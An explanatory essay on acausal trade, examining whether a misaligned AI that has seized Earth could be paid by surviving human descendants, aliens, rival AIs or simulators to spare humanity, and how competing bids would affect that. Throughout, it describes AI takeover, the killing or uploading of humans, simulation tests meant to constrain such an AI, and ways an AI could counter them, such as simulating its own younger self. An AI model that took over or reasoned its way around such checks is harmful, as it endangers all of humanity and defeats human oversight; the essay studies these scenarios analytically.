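# Rival bidders for Earth and humanity in acausal trade

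## Acausal offers to an AI that has taken over

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Since at least 2007, people who worry about artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether a superintelligent AI that took control of Earth and did not care about humans either way would have any reason to leave them alive. Some think it would, because civilizations elsewhere would do something it wants in return. Those civilizations could be in a region of space too far away for any signal ever to travel between them and Earth, or in another branch of the quantum multiverse, the set of parallel histories into which the world keeps dividing on one interpretation of quantum mechanics.

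But if friendly civilizations can make such offers, so can anyone else, including parties who want Earth for its matter or have their own plans for its inhabitants. How much comfort humans should take from acausal trade therefore depends on who else is bidding. The debate has taken place mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and uses its own shorthand. A "misaligned" AI has goals other than those its makers intended. "Paperclips" stand for whatever such an AI wants more of, however odd. An "aligned civilization", human-descended or alien, has an AI that shares its makers' values.

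### How parties trade without contact

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two computer programs run on separate machines in separate rooms, and each must print C (cooperate) or D (defect) at the same moment. Each program scores better with D whatever the other prints, but both score better if both print C than if both print D. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies FairBot, a program that can read its opponent's code. FairBot searches, up to some fixed length, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It prints C if it finds one and D otherwise. Two FairBots with enough room to search both find their proofs and print C. Each decides before the other has printed anything, and neither affects the other. Even so, no opponent can ever print D while FairBot prints C, because FairBot prints C only if it has proved that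 the opponent will too.

Acausal trade extends this to parties with different goals. LessWrong's *acausal trade* gives a toy case in which one agent values time, another values space, and each may find itself in a universe rich in what the other wants. In such a universe, an agent can produce little for itself but a great deal for the other. If each produces for the other because it expects the same in return, both get more of what they value. Neither needs to know that the other exists, since an agent can estimate how likely a suitable partner is and scale its effort to match. Backing out at the last moment gains nothing, because a partner able to predict well enough to trade would have predicted that too. The trade still requires that the parties can predict each other and that the weaker one has something the stronger one values enough to trade for.

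The theories of choice that recommend this are collectively called logical decision theory. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

What follows assumes that sufficiently capable agents can and do trade acausally. Adherents of causal decision theory, who weigh only what an act causes, doubt this because, as Stuart Armstrong noted in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), an agent that follows the theory will not cooperate with anyone whose choice it cannot affect. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that agents willing to give up resources in truly one-shot cases would prosper, since competition would select against them.

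### Ten planets for one

The most concrete version of the hope is David Matolcsi's plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity solves alignment and its descendants settle a large part of the universe, they would use a small fraction of their wealth to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough that an AI just clever enough to take over its world could not tell it was in one. The descendants would give an AI ten planets in the real universe if it stabilized its world, let the humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and rewrote its own code to guarantee this before it was smart enough to investigate whether its world was real. An AI that harmed the humans, or began investigating before rewriting its code, could expect at best a server to run on.

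An AI that really has taken over has to allow for some probability *p* that it is one of the simulated ones. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one planet with probability 1 − *p*. An AI that values planets in proportion to their number should therefore spare the humans when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi listed the rewards an AI could earn. Leaving the humans nicely alone earns ten planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number killed during the takeover. The AI earns two planets if it keeps only some free human population alive, or if it kills everyone and runs their uploads (digital copies of their minds) in a virtual world, provided the copies really have experiences. Improvements to Earth can earn another ten.

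Despite the post's title, Matolcsi does not think the AI is being tricked, and treats the plan as a form of acausal trade that is easier to reason about. The simulations are meant for AIs that would never think about distant trading partners on their own. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* makes the related point that trade through simulations works even under causal decision theory. The deal is simpler without simulations. People in a branch where things went well turn ten of their planets into paperclips, and in exchange an AI in a branch where things went badly leaves one planet alone.

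Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about surviving superintelligence, pointed out that survivors would have trouble knowing what to pay. Some misaligned AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and survivors couldn't easily work out which AI killed their counterparts. Matolcsi tentatively replied that they don't need to know. They can simulate how humans come to build misaligned AIs, draw a fair sample of the resulting goals, and spread the payment across that sample. Each AI can then expect its own goal to appear among the payments about as often as it appears among AIs that take over.

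Someone might give ten planets in exchange for one if their preferences have diminishing returns, meaning that each further planet is worth less to them than the one before. A person who owns a billion planets, and mainly wants friends and their children not to die, loses very little by giving up ten. A total utilitarian counts all happiness equally and can fill every extra planet with more of it, so Matolcsi concedes that the deal is a bad one for such a person. He expects that at least a small faction of any free future society will think the deal worthwhile and give up some of its own planets.

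Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to decision theory on the forum, was not convinced. Dai argued that the value people today get from extra money falls steeply partly because they spend it on means to other ends, and those opportunities run out. Future people who spend directly on what they ultimately value may not have diminishing returns at all, and a promise made now cannot bind them. Matolcsi agreed that the promise could not bind them, but thought people would keep a solemn one if it cost them a hundred-millionth of their wealth. The size of the friendly offer depends on this guess about the psychology of future people.

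### What sparing Earth costs the AI

A bid is something the AI values that a party would give it in return for a stated treatment of Earth or humans. The AI's reservation price is the least it would accept, which equals what it would gain by using Earth or the humans for its own ends. A bid below that price would not change what the AI does.

Most obviously, an AI that spares Earth gives up the planet's matter, which is all that the ten-for-one calculation counts. It also gives up some sunlight. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagined an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of collectors and would have to leave a gap for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r* on a sphere of radius *d*, so it intercepts *r*²/4*d*² of the light. With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, that is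 about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky calculated this small fraction to argue that its smallness does not help humanity. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to whoever asks. He would trade it for something he wanted more, if he could not get that thing for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI would need little in exchange for sparing Earth, but someone would still have to provide it.

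Time is probably the largest part of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. An AI in a hurry might do best by turning the whole Earth into its first factory, which would leave the planet uninhabitable. Sparing the humans would then slow its expansion, and the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Toby Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that the loss is about one part in five billion each year. This is a fraction of everything the AI could ever reach, whereas Yudkowsky's similar sunlight figure is a fraction of one star's light. Using Ord's work, Matolcsi puts the loss at three galaxies a year, so a single month's delay would forfeit a quarter of a galaxy, far more than ten planets could make up for.

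Matolcsi accepts this and proposes a larger offer. If the AI cares about delay, the buyers should find out how much it expects to lose and promise it a considerably larger share of their own territory. Competition from expanding aliens could increase the loss, but the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, or they would have arrived already, so he infers that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million from a year's delay. By volume the loss may be nearer three parts in a hundred million, which hardly affects the argument. He thinks enough people care about not losing their families to raise some fraction of one part in ten million.

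Later estimates are lower. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that keeping humans physically alive would delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The loss also depends on what the AI preserves. Keeping Earth intact would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Keeping living humans in a shelter on a ruined planet would take less, and keeping only uploads might take something like a trillionth. Greenblatt allows that even a month's delay could matter a lot to an AI that strongly prefers its rewards soon, or to several AIs racing one another with no way to agree to slow down.

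### Why a planet in a thin branch is worth less

An offer from another branch must also be adjusted for that branch's weight. In quantum mechanics, a branch's weight is its squared amplitude, which serves as a probability in ordinary uses of the theory. An AI that cares about paperclips in every branch will value them in proportion to the weight of the branch they are in. Suppose the buyers' branches have total weight *w*ᵦ and the buyers offer *x* planets, while the branches where the AI took over have total weight *w*ₐ and the AI values what it would give up at *c* planets. The AI gains from the deal only if *w*ᵦ*x* is greater than *w*ₐ*c*. If the weights are equal, an offer of ten planets for one is generous. If the buyers' branches have a hundredth of the weight of the AI's, the AI gains only if it is offered more than a hundred planets for each one it gives up.

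Soares and Matolcsi argued longest about how much weight the friendly branches have. Soares warned against reading a 20% chance of solving alignment as 20% of branches. The 20% expresses observers' ignorance, and the facts may already heavily favor one outcome. If saving humanity would have required 75 independent coin flips to all land right, the survivors' branches have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the weight of the others, and survivors who spent all their matter would struggle to buy a single star.

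Matolcsi and Greenblatt found that number hard to believe. Quantum chance decides which people are conceived and, later, who falls ill in a critical year, so luckier versions of the same generation ought to exist with far more weight than that. They added that anyone who thinks outcomes are so insensitive to chance should doubt that a career in AI safety is worth having. Soares granted that a change fifty years back would very likely be enough to change the outcome. But he replied that the earlier the histories diverge, the more doomed worlds the survivors have to care about, and the less closely related they are to any one of them. He had also argued that buyers would waste most of their resources on fallen civilizations that never existed, because they couldn't tell them from real ones. He withdrew that argument after a private exchange with Matolcsi.

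Both sides assume that branch weights ought to guide choice, which *Against Many Worlds* (2026) disputes. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to derive this rule from principles of rational choice. The paper's objection is that nobody can show that a principle improves an agent's chances of success without already having a notion of chance. If the objection holds, there is no agreed rate for exchanging a planet in one branch for a planet in another, and the inequality above is unjustified.

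### Earth for sale, and humans for sale

So far "sparing Earth" has covered two different goods. One is the planet's resources, which include its matter, sunlight, and the time an AI saves by building on it at once. The other is the humans, whether alive or kept as records. An AI could strip the planet for one bidder and keep the people in a shelter or on a disk for another, so a bid for the resources need not compete with a bid for the people. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets is for both together, a free population on a living Earth, which makes it the kind of offer most exposed to rival bids for either one.

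In all these deals the humans on the conquered Earth are the goods, and the terms only have to suit the AI that supplies them and the buyer that pays. Matolcsi does give present-day people a small part, since their willingness to pay if they win is evidence that others like them will pay. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning house and resolves to do the same when grown, and who deserves hardly any of the credit for the rescue. Whoever is right about credit, the buyer sets the terms. Matolcsi's extra ten planets are for improvements that Earth's inhabitants do not really disapprove of, but the inhabitants get that say only because this buyer included the condition. A buyer with other tastes could leave it out, and an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to put it back.

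Soares suspects that friendly offers may lose to others. Besides the human descendants in Matolcsi's plan, the possible bidders are:

- other aligned civilizations, aliens included, perhaps joined in an insurance pool whose surviving members pay the AIs of those that failed to spare their makers;
- misaligned AIs in other branches, which would want Earth's matter made into their own sort of paperclip;
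- simulators who would reward an AI for something other than leaving humans alone;
- aliens the AI meets in its own universe, to whom it could sell stored minds, meaning brain scans or other records from which a person could be run or rebuilt;
- parties with strange or hostile wishes about what humans should become or undergo;
- extortionists, who would want humans chiefly as a way to threaten those who care about them.

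## Competing offers for Earth's resources

Soares raised the problem of rival bidders in 2022, two years before Matolcsi published his plan. He imagined friendly parties elsewhere trying to buy one star system for the humans whom a misaligned AI had displaced. Although a star system is only about one part in 10²⁴ of everything such an AI could reach, the buyers would still have to offer paperclips for it. Soares asked why anyone with paperclips to offer would spend them on humans when they could ask for giant gold obelisks. He thought that few parties care about humans in particular, and that they would have to divide their spare resources among a great many other causes. It was not clear to him that a star system for the AI's creators "outbids the competition".

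In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gave the example of an AI that wants staples and has taken over another doomed branch. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI that holds Earth will turn its own last planet into staples. The staple-maker's branch also has more weight than the human branch that wants to rescue these particular humans, so each of its planets counts for more. Soares suspected that humans who survived elsewhere, if they could make a sufficient offer at all, would have to give up almost everything they owned. He told Greenblatt that whether a friendly deal beats the AI's other deals depends on how the AI weighs the multiverse, how quickly its goals saturate, and "who else is bidding".

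Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that humans should be hard to outbid because some of them would give far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values planets in proportion to their number would not. Neither of them worked through how an AI would choose among several bids at once. This matters because a better offer from somebody else does not always leave the humans worse off.

### How the AI would rank its bids

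Suppose the AI values planets in proportion to their number. To compare bids, it adjusts each one for branch weight and divides by the number of planets the bidder wants in return, which gives a rate. It rejects any bid with a rate below one, because it would do better by making paperclips from those planets itself. It accepts the other bids from the highest rate down until it runs out of planets or bids, and makes paperclips from any planets left over.

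Soares thought that once a friendly bid is above the AI's reservation price, the remaining question is how many better offers the AI receives. But better offers hurt the humans only if accepting them uses up the AI's planets.

A toy case, with numbers made up for this report, shows why. The AI holds 1,000 planets, including Earth, and without trade it would end up with 1,000 planets' worth of paperclips. Human descendants, whose branches have a tenth of the weight of the AI's, want it to leave Earth alone. An offer of 10 planets is worth 1 to the AI, the same as it could get by using Earth, and an offer of 30 is worth 3. Rival staple-makers, whose branches weigh the same as the AI's, offer 2 planets for every planet the AI turns into staples.

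| Planets the rivals want | Planets the humans offer | AI's total if the humans get Earth | AI's total if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 600 | 30 | 1,602 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2,001 | 2,000 |

When the rivals want 600 planets, they pay twice the rate of the lower human offer, but this doesn't change the outcome for Earth. The AI still breaks even on Earth, and an eleventh planet from the humans would decide it in their favor. Everyone gets what they asked for as long as the rivals want fewer than 1,000 planets. Once they want all 1,000, Earth has another buyer at a price of 2, and the humans have to offer more than 20 planets, double the earlier threshold. But the rivals have to hand over 2,000 planets to get 1,000, and it is hard to see who would want to do that.

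Bidders for Earth cannot see each other's bids, so humans could not raise theirs in response, as they could in an ordinary auction. Human descendants would have to estimate what others are offering, and if they guess too low, they lose Earth without ever learning why. This gives them a reason to offer more than they think is needed. Matolcsi already wants the offer to be worth much more to the AI than what it gives up, to allow for the AI's doubts about whether humans could ever have solved alignment, and the same margin would protect against modest competition.

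An AI whose goals saturate would rank bids differently. If it wants only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task, extra planets are worth little to it whoever offers them, and it would care more about improving its odds of success. Matolcsi thinks humans could get a much better deal from such an AI, perhaps even getting it to hand over power. Greenblatt replied that other parties would make the AI similar offers, and that this competition would raise what it could demand in return until humans no longer got an unusually good deal. Humans might still get Earth from such an AI, but they should not expect to get the universe for little in return.

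### What a rival would have to want

A staple-maker can have its staples made out of Mars, so its offer puts Earth at risk only in some circumstances. It might want so many staples that the AI runs out of other planets, it might want Earth in particular, or it might make its offer conditional on the AI refusing the humans.

Only enormous demand could use up the AI's planets. The AI could reach something like 10²² stars or more, and rivals would have to give up twice its whole universe, after adjusting for branch weight, to buy all of it at 2 for 1. A coalition with a great deal of weight might buy out one AI in a low-weight branch, but buyers could not do this to misaligned AIs in general, because they would need to own twice as much as all the sellers together. Soares is right that there are countless things to want besides humans, but the number of different goals doesn't change the total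 required, since each bidder has to give up resources for the planets it wants.

If rivals did buy all the AI's galaxies, the humans would pay more for delay as well as for the planet. An AI that slows its expansion for the humans' sake loses galaxies it could have sold at 2, so a delay costs it twice as much. If the rivals leave even a small share of the AI's galaxies unsold, the lost galaxies come out of that share, and the price of delay doesn't change.

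A rival that wants Earth itself competes directly with the humans. Matolcsi says he would give up a galaxy in the worlds where humans win to keep Earth in a world where they lose. A large galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars, so even if the humans' worlds have only a tenth of the branch weight of the AI's, the offer is worth ten billion stars to the AI. A rival would have to offer more than that for one small planet. But a rival that wants only Earth's rock and metal might not need to outbid the humans, since it could let them move to a shelter somewhere else. Humans who insist on staying on a living Earth would lose more often than humans who would accept the shelter.

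One commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that this understates how widely others want Earth. "Everybody wants to eat Earth," the commenter wrote, comparing the planet to a Thneed, the all-purpose garment in Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax* that everyone needs. Some trades work because the two sides value different things. An AI that runs painful simulations of humans might get nearly as much information from painless ones, and humans would offer a lot for the switch. But when both sides want the same matter, handing it over only moves the loss from one to the other, and the resources spent arranging the trade make it worse than no trade. Matolcsi answered that most AIs want Earth no more than any other planet, while he wants it much more than ten distant planets, which makes a trade possible. He granted that an AI with some deep interest in Earth itself would be a hard case. Such an AI would have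 a higher reservation price for Earth even without rival bidders.

A rival could shut the humans out at the lowest price by paying the AI to refuse their offer. In the toy case, the human offer of 30 planets is worth 3 to the AI, and the AI would get 1 from Earth without the deal, so selling to the humans adds 2. A rival that wanted the humans to have nothing could therefore pay the AI slightly more than 2 to turn them down, even if it had no use for Earth. If the humans raised their bid to a galaxy, the refusal would cost about as much as a galaxy, so a large bid gives some protection. Staple-makers have no reason to demand exclusivity, since humans on Earth do not reduce the number of staples. The demand might come from parties with views about what should happen to humans, and they raise different problems.

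At the other extreme, one object may satisfy two requests. Matolcsi mentions AIs that agree to make objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, if that uses less material than making the two separately. Such a deal would not change the human offer for Earth.

### Who would pay more than one for one

Soares's staple-maker gives two planets in its own branch for one in the paperclip-maker's branch. This trade cannot benefit both AIs if each values planets in proportion to their number. Let the staple-maker's branch have weight *w*ₛ and the paperclip-maker's branch have weight *w*ₚ. The staple-maker gives up two planets of staples, worth 2*w*ₛ to it, and gets one worth *w*ₚ, so it gains only if *w*ₚ is greater than 2*w*ₛ. The paperclip-maker gives up one planet of paperclips, worth *w*ₚ to it, and gets two worth 2*w*ₛ in total, so it gains only if 2*w*ₛ is greater than *w*ₚ.

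The same thing happens at any other ratio. Soares gave his staple-maker a thicker branch, which makes its two planets more valuable to both the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker. Their value rises by the same factor for each, so the thicker branch doesn't help them reach a deal.

Trade between such AIs could still work if they were better at making different things, as with the agents that value space and time. Perhaps physical conditions in one branch happen to suit staples. But Soares argued in 2022 that paperclips take the fewest resources to make in a universe where an AI is already making them, because using any other place adds transaction costs and friction. By the same logic, staples take the fewest resources to make where the staple-maker is. If each AI could make only nine-tenths as much of the other's product from a planet, an even swap would leave each with a tenth less of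 its own product than if it had not traded. Soares directed his argument at friendly buyers who hope to fill distant universes with paperclips, but it applies equally to the staple-maker.

Two AIs could also disagree about how much weight their branches have. The two-for-one deal works if the staple-maker thinks the paperclip-maker's branch has more than twice the weight of its own, while the paperclip-maker thinks the ratio is below two. Nobody has given a reason to expect such disagreements to be common or to favor trade. An AI that cared more about its own branch than about others would trade less.

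Diminishing returns better explain what Soares had in mind, since he spoke of the staple-maker's *last* two planets. An AI that already has a vast number of staples at home might hardly care about the last two planets' worth. But then it needs a separate reason to care about one more planet of staples somewhere else, such as wanting staples to exist in every branch without much minding how many. Similarly, a party that wants one gold obelisk in each universe might give a thousand planets for it. The AI would accept, put the obelisk on any spare rock, and still have Earth to trade. Buyers like this can offer very high rates because they want so little, and for the same reason they seldom get in the humans' way.

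This reasoning also removes total utilitarians from the friendly side, as Matolcsi conceded. Soares made a similar point in 2022, that a friendly coalition could create flourishing civilizations with the fewest resources in universes that already have an aligned AI. He also doubted that survivors would make half a universe of paperclips in exchange for half a universe of good things when they could make the good things themselves. Apart from the special cases above, the bidders who would give more than one unit of resources for each unit they receive are those who care about something particular in the AI's branch. Matolcsi expects such parties to be quite rare among AIs, because other AIs have nothing in this universe they already want to protect. The surviving humans do, since the people on the conquered Earth are versions of themselves and their families.

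Some possible bidders come from branches of history in which another species built a civilization on Earth. One commenter imagined that the crocodile-like reptiles of the Triassic had a 20% chance of producing a civilization with its own aligned AI. Of the branches from that time, perhaps 5% would produce humans, and 0.01% would end with an AI aligned to humans. The reptile civilizations would then have 2,000 times the weight of the human civilizations with aligned AI, and the commenter worried that a misaligned AI might commit itself early to serving whichever coalition was richest. The percentages are invented, but the real weights could easily be this unequal.

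Such a coalition could certainly outbid the humans. But if it values planets in proportion to their number, it has no more reason than the staple-maker to offer more for a planet than it is worth to them. It would need to want something particular on Earth, such as the welfare of living crocodiles. Matolcsi doubted a similar suggestion about the descendants of crows, because humans do not care much more about baboons than about hippos. Even if he is wrong, the AI could look after the crocodiles without getting rid of the people. A more worrying possibility, which Greenblatt mentioned in passing, is aliens who would use a huge share of their resources to perform rituals on the original civilization. Greenblatt was skeptical that such aliens exist, but agreed that they could win if they did.

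### How much the friendly bidders can afford

Soares has better support on the size of the friendly bid. His 75 coin flips mark the point at which survivors could just about buy one star, though his 2022 figure of 10²⁴ star systems would put it nearer to 80. He did not mean the number as an estimate of humanity's chances, although Matolcsi at first took it as something like one.

He later explained that he was describing one end of a scale, where people have already heard the AI's factories coming and hope that some version of themselves, identical up to that moment, survived and will compensate the AI. Almost no branches contain such survivors. Earlier points of divergence bring in more branches where humans did well, and Soares wanted to know whether at any point the survivors had enough resources to offer a star for everybody.

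Humans who only want to keep Earth don't need a whole star. Earth has about 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass, so survivors who traded everything they had could still get that much matter even if their survival had depended on winning as many as 93 coin flips. But nobody will trade everything, and the AI loses vastly more by giving up time than by giving up matter. Suppose survivors offer one ten-millionth of their territory, the upper end of what Matolcsi thinks people would readily give. Using his and Greenblatt's estimates of what the AI gives up, the minimum weight the survivors' branches need, relative to the AI's, for the trade to work is as follows.

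| What the AI gives up | Share of all it could reach | Least relative weight of the survivors' branches | The same in coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's delay, with aliens expanding nearby | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | about 3 |
| A year's delay, without aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 | about 9 |
| A month's delay, without aliens | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 6,000 | 12 to 13 |
| Resources to keep uploads | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 16 to 17 |
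| Earth's matter and nothing else | 1 in 10²⁸ | 1 in 10²¹ | about 70 |

Each time competition doubles the price of the AI's planets, every row loses one coin flip. If staple-makers bought everything at 2 for 1, survivors could afford a year's delay at 8 flips instead of 9. A thousandfold increase would take off ten flips. That would barely affect the price of matter, but survivors could not afford a year's delay unless their branches outweighed the AI's. Rivals who pay 2 for 1 are therefore a small problem compared with thin branches.

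Soares, Matolcsi and Greenblatt never fully agreed on how thin the branches are. Soares's best guess was that saving a doomed humanity from the present day would take more than 75 quantum coin flips, though he admitted he had not thought hard about how best to use them.

Greenblatt argued that the number had to be much smaller, using Soares as an example. Suppose that Soares's work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by at least one in ten billion, which he presumably believes if he thinks the work worthwhile. Whether he was born at all depended on about one bit of quantum chance some 35 years earlier. So a single bit can shift the odds by one in ten billion, and 75 bits must do at least as well. Greenblatt called the argument messy because it averages over worlds in which Soares's work matters and worlds in which it does not. If it holds, the survivors' branches have at least one ten-billionth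 of the total weight, which corresponds to about 33 coin flips. That is far fewer than 75, but in the table it is enough only for Earth's matter. Greenblatt conceded that a weight of one in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective".

Matolcsi pointed out that distant relatives have more branches as well as more people to rescue, and that only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters. The table already uses that ratio, so the many doomed worlds that distant survivors have to care about don't justify a further discount on top of the one for thin branches.

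Soares gave an example in which one branch in a billion is wise enough to survive, and its people would like to help all the others. They can flip 30 quantum coins to choose one fallen civilization out of the billion, and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Across all the branches, every fallen civilization then gets the equivalent of 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe. With 4 × 10²² stars in reach, that is nearly 40 million stars. This would easily compensate the AI for a planet, but for only a few minutes of delay. The AI could give the humans somewhere to live after it had finished with Earth, if it had kept any record from which to bring them back.

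Greenblatt preferred to count every evolved species, whether or not it resembled humans. If evolved life controls 1% of reality and spends a millionth of its wealth saving others, that amounts to one part in a hundred million of reality, enough to buy about fifty years' delay at Ord's rate of loss. Rivals would have to raise the price of everything the AI owns fiftyfold before that bid bought less than a year. Soares was willing to accept the 1%, but doubted that aliens would spend a millionth of their wealth on strangers when they could concentrate on creatures more like themselves.

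### Transaction costs and timing

Trading at a distance also uses up resources. Someone has to work out what the AI wants, predict whether it will keep its side of the deal, and make paperclips in a place that has never made them. Soares allowed for this when he restated Greenblatt's case for an insurance pool. In his version, surviving civilizations spend a millionth of their resources on rescue, one civilization in a thousand survives, and the AI charges a thousandfold markup for distance, fees and the need to improve on other offers. The humans end up with the equivalent of a trillionth of a universe.

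Greenblatt called this a reasonable summary. Without the markup, the payment would be a billionth, enough to cover five years' delay. With a thousandfold markup, it covers less than two days, or perhaps resources for uploads. No one has tried to estimate the markup, so the factor of a thousand is a placeholder, but it affects what the humans get more than any staple-maker paying 2 for 1 would.

Friendly buyers also have other uses for their resources. Soares imagined a competent civilization with a small group of rogues who might have launched an AI before it was ready. That civilization could work out almost exactly what the rogues' AI would have wanted, and protect its own people by offering the AI resources to spare the branches where the rogues succeeded. Soares guessed that there are enough opportunities like this to use up the civilization's whole insurance budget. Rescuers might also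 run copies of the lost humans at home without involving the misaligned AI, which would avoid the overhead of a trade. One commenter on Matolcsi's post was unsure whether to prefer saving humanity in other branches or rebuilding Earth as a reserve in a branch that had already won. If buyers choose these alternatives, the friendly bid for Earth shrinks even if no rival raises its own.

Greenblatt also raised a problem of timing. The AI makes most of the sacrifices needed to spare living humans during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant parties. If those parties know that the AI's early decisions cannot respond to theirs, they have no reason to reward those decisions, and the AI can work that out too. Greenblatt thought that a binding and well-specified commitment from humanity might be enough to solve this problem, as long as aliens or other branches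 made similar commitments.

A staple-maker can wait a million years for the AI to become an excellent predictor and still get its planet. Bidders for Earth's sunlight can also wait, because until the AI has built its shell of solar collectors, it loses nothing by letting Earth keep the tiny fraction of the Sun's output that Yudkowsky calculated. But anyone who wants humans to stay alive on Earth has to influence the AI at the very beginning, when it is in the greatest hurry and understands distant trade least. An AI that does not yet know what anyone will offer can scan humans' brains before it takes the planet apart, which takes few resources, and decide later whom to trade the scans to.

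## Competing offers made through simulations

A simulator can influence an AI early on, when the AI understands distant trade least. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation only has to consider who might be watching it now and what they would like to see, without predicting anyone far away. In Matolcsi's plan, the simulators reward AIs that spare humans, so any AI that may be simulated has a reason to spare them, but other simulators could reward different behavior.

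Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it on the SL4 message board in 2007. It appears briefly in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as "anthropic capture", which the EA Forum classes as a way of controlling an AI's capabilities. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* formally models a similar idea on a small scale. A designer tests an AI several times on the same choice before the real task, and each time the AI can take the action the designer prefers or the one it prefers itself. The designer restricts the AI's memory so that it doesn't know whether or how often it has faced the choice before, and the designer can use the test results to decide whether to deploy it. An AI that takes the action it prefers may therefore be in a test and lose its chance of being deployed.

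In that model the AI faces one designer and knows what the designer wants. An AI that has taken over Earth would have to guess who the simulators are and what they want from it.

### Kindness or corkscrews

Soares objected in 2022 that nothing about being in a simulation suggests that the simulators reward kindness to humans. They might as easily reward an AI for pursuing its own goals very well, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews as well as paperclips. He did not think an AI should take the corkscrew hypothesis seriously either. He argued that people settle on kind simulators because they want things to turn out well. One forum commenter suggested a studio that tests AIs for a video game and releases whichever performs best; an AI in that test would gain nothing by sparing anyone.

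Matolcsi replied that the AI can reason about motives. The obvious candidates for wanting to simulate this particular planet on the brink of building superintelligence are whoever went on to conquer the universe from there. That could be humans with an aligned AI or a misaligned AI, and he thinks the humans have at least as good a reason to do it. So the AI should think the simulators are friendly with a probability at least equal to humanity's chance of having won. He wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mainly in the hope that an AI would find it and take it as evidence that some humans do want to run these simulations.

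This narrows the field of rival bidders, but the guarantee is weak. If humanity had a 1% chance of winning, Matolcsi's minimum is also 1% of the simulators, and misaligned AIs could be the other 99%. The argument is also weaker against corkscrew-makers than it seems, because they don't need any interest in Earth. If they want AIs everywhere to make corkscrews, they can simulate many kinds of AI, some of which will resemble Earth's.

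A simulated AI that is asked for corkscrews can make them from Mars and leave Earth alone, just as it could for an ordinary rival bidder. Humans lose only if a request conflicts with sparing them. Rewarding an AI for pursuing its own goals as efficiently as possible would create such a conflict, since that could mean turning Earth into a factory. Rewarding caution would too, because Matolcsi requires the AI to commit itself before it investigates whether its world is real, and another simulator might prefer AIs that investigate first.

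### The many-gods objection

Matolcsi lists "too many possible simulators" as one way his plan could fail. An AI that thinks of enough reasons for simulating Earth might become so uncertain that a successful humanity no longer stands out as a likely simulator. It might then ignore simulators, or do what the most likely ones want, whether or not they are friendly. He can't rule this out, but he doubts that many hypotheses about the simulators would be about as likely as the human one.

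The worry resembles the many-gods objection, a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is small. The objection is that other possible gods might reward different conduct, or punish those who worship the wrong one, so the wager gives no guidance. Any god with some chance of existing offers an infinite expected reward, so there is no obvious way to compare the bets.

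Simulators' offers are easier to compare when the rewards are planets. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a friendly simulation, where it gets 10 planets for sparing Earth. It thinks there is a 30% chance that it is in a rival's simulation, where it gets 2 planets for destroying Earth, and a 50% chance that its world is real, where Earth is worth one planet to it. On average, sparing Earth gains it 2 planets from the friendly simulator, but loses it 0.6 from the rival and 0.5 in the real world. That is a net gain of 0.9 planets, even though a rival simulation is more likely than a friendly one. If the rival offered 5 planets, the AI would break even, and if it offered more, the AI would destroy Earth.

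Opposed requests therefore cancel only if probability times payment is the same on both sides. Nothing guarantees this, although an AI with no idea who the simulators are might treat the two sides as equal by default. The most likely simulator doesn't automatically win either, at least when the AI values planets in proportion to their number, because a large human offer can make up for a low probability. This is why Matolcsi says that the number of simulations and the size of the payments should depend on how likely humanity was to succeed.

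Matolcsi noticed that for humans, who may also be simulated, the usual argument reverses Pascal's wager. It holds that a god almost certainly exists, but that people should act as if there were none because they could do so much more in that case. He doesn't quite accept this, because simulators might live in a far larger universe and be willing to share a small part of it. He also has no clear idea of what they would want from humans.

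### An AI that simulates its younger self

An AI's later self has the clearest reason of any rival bidder to reward it for pursuing its own goals. Lucius Bushnaq raised this in a comment beginning "Two can play this game" on Matolcsi's post. After wiping out humanity, the AI could run simulations of its own youth in which the young AI takes over and does as it likes. The simulations would only have to be good enough to fool a young AI. If there are enough of them, the young AI will think it is probably in one of them rather than in a simulation run by humans.

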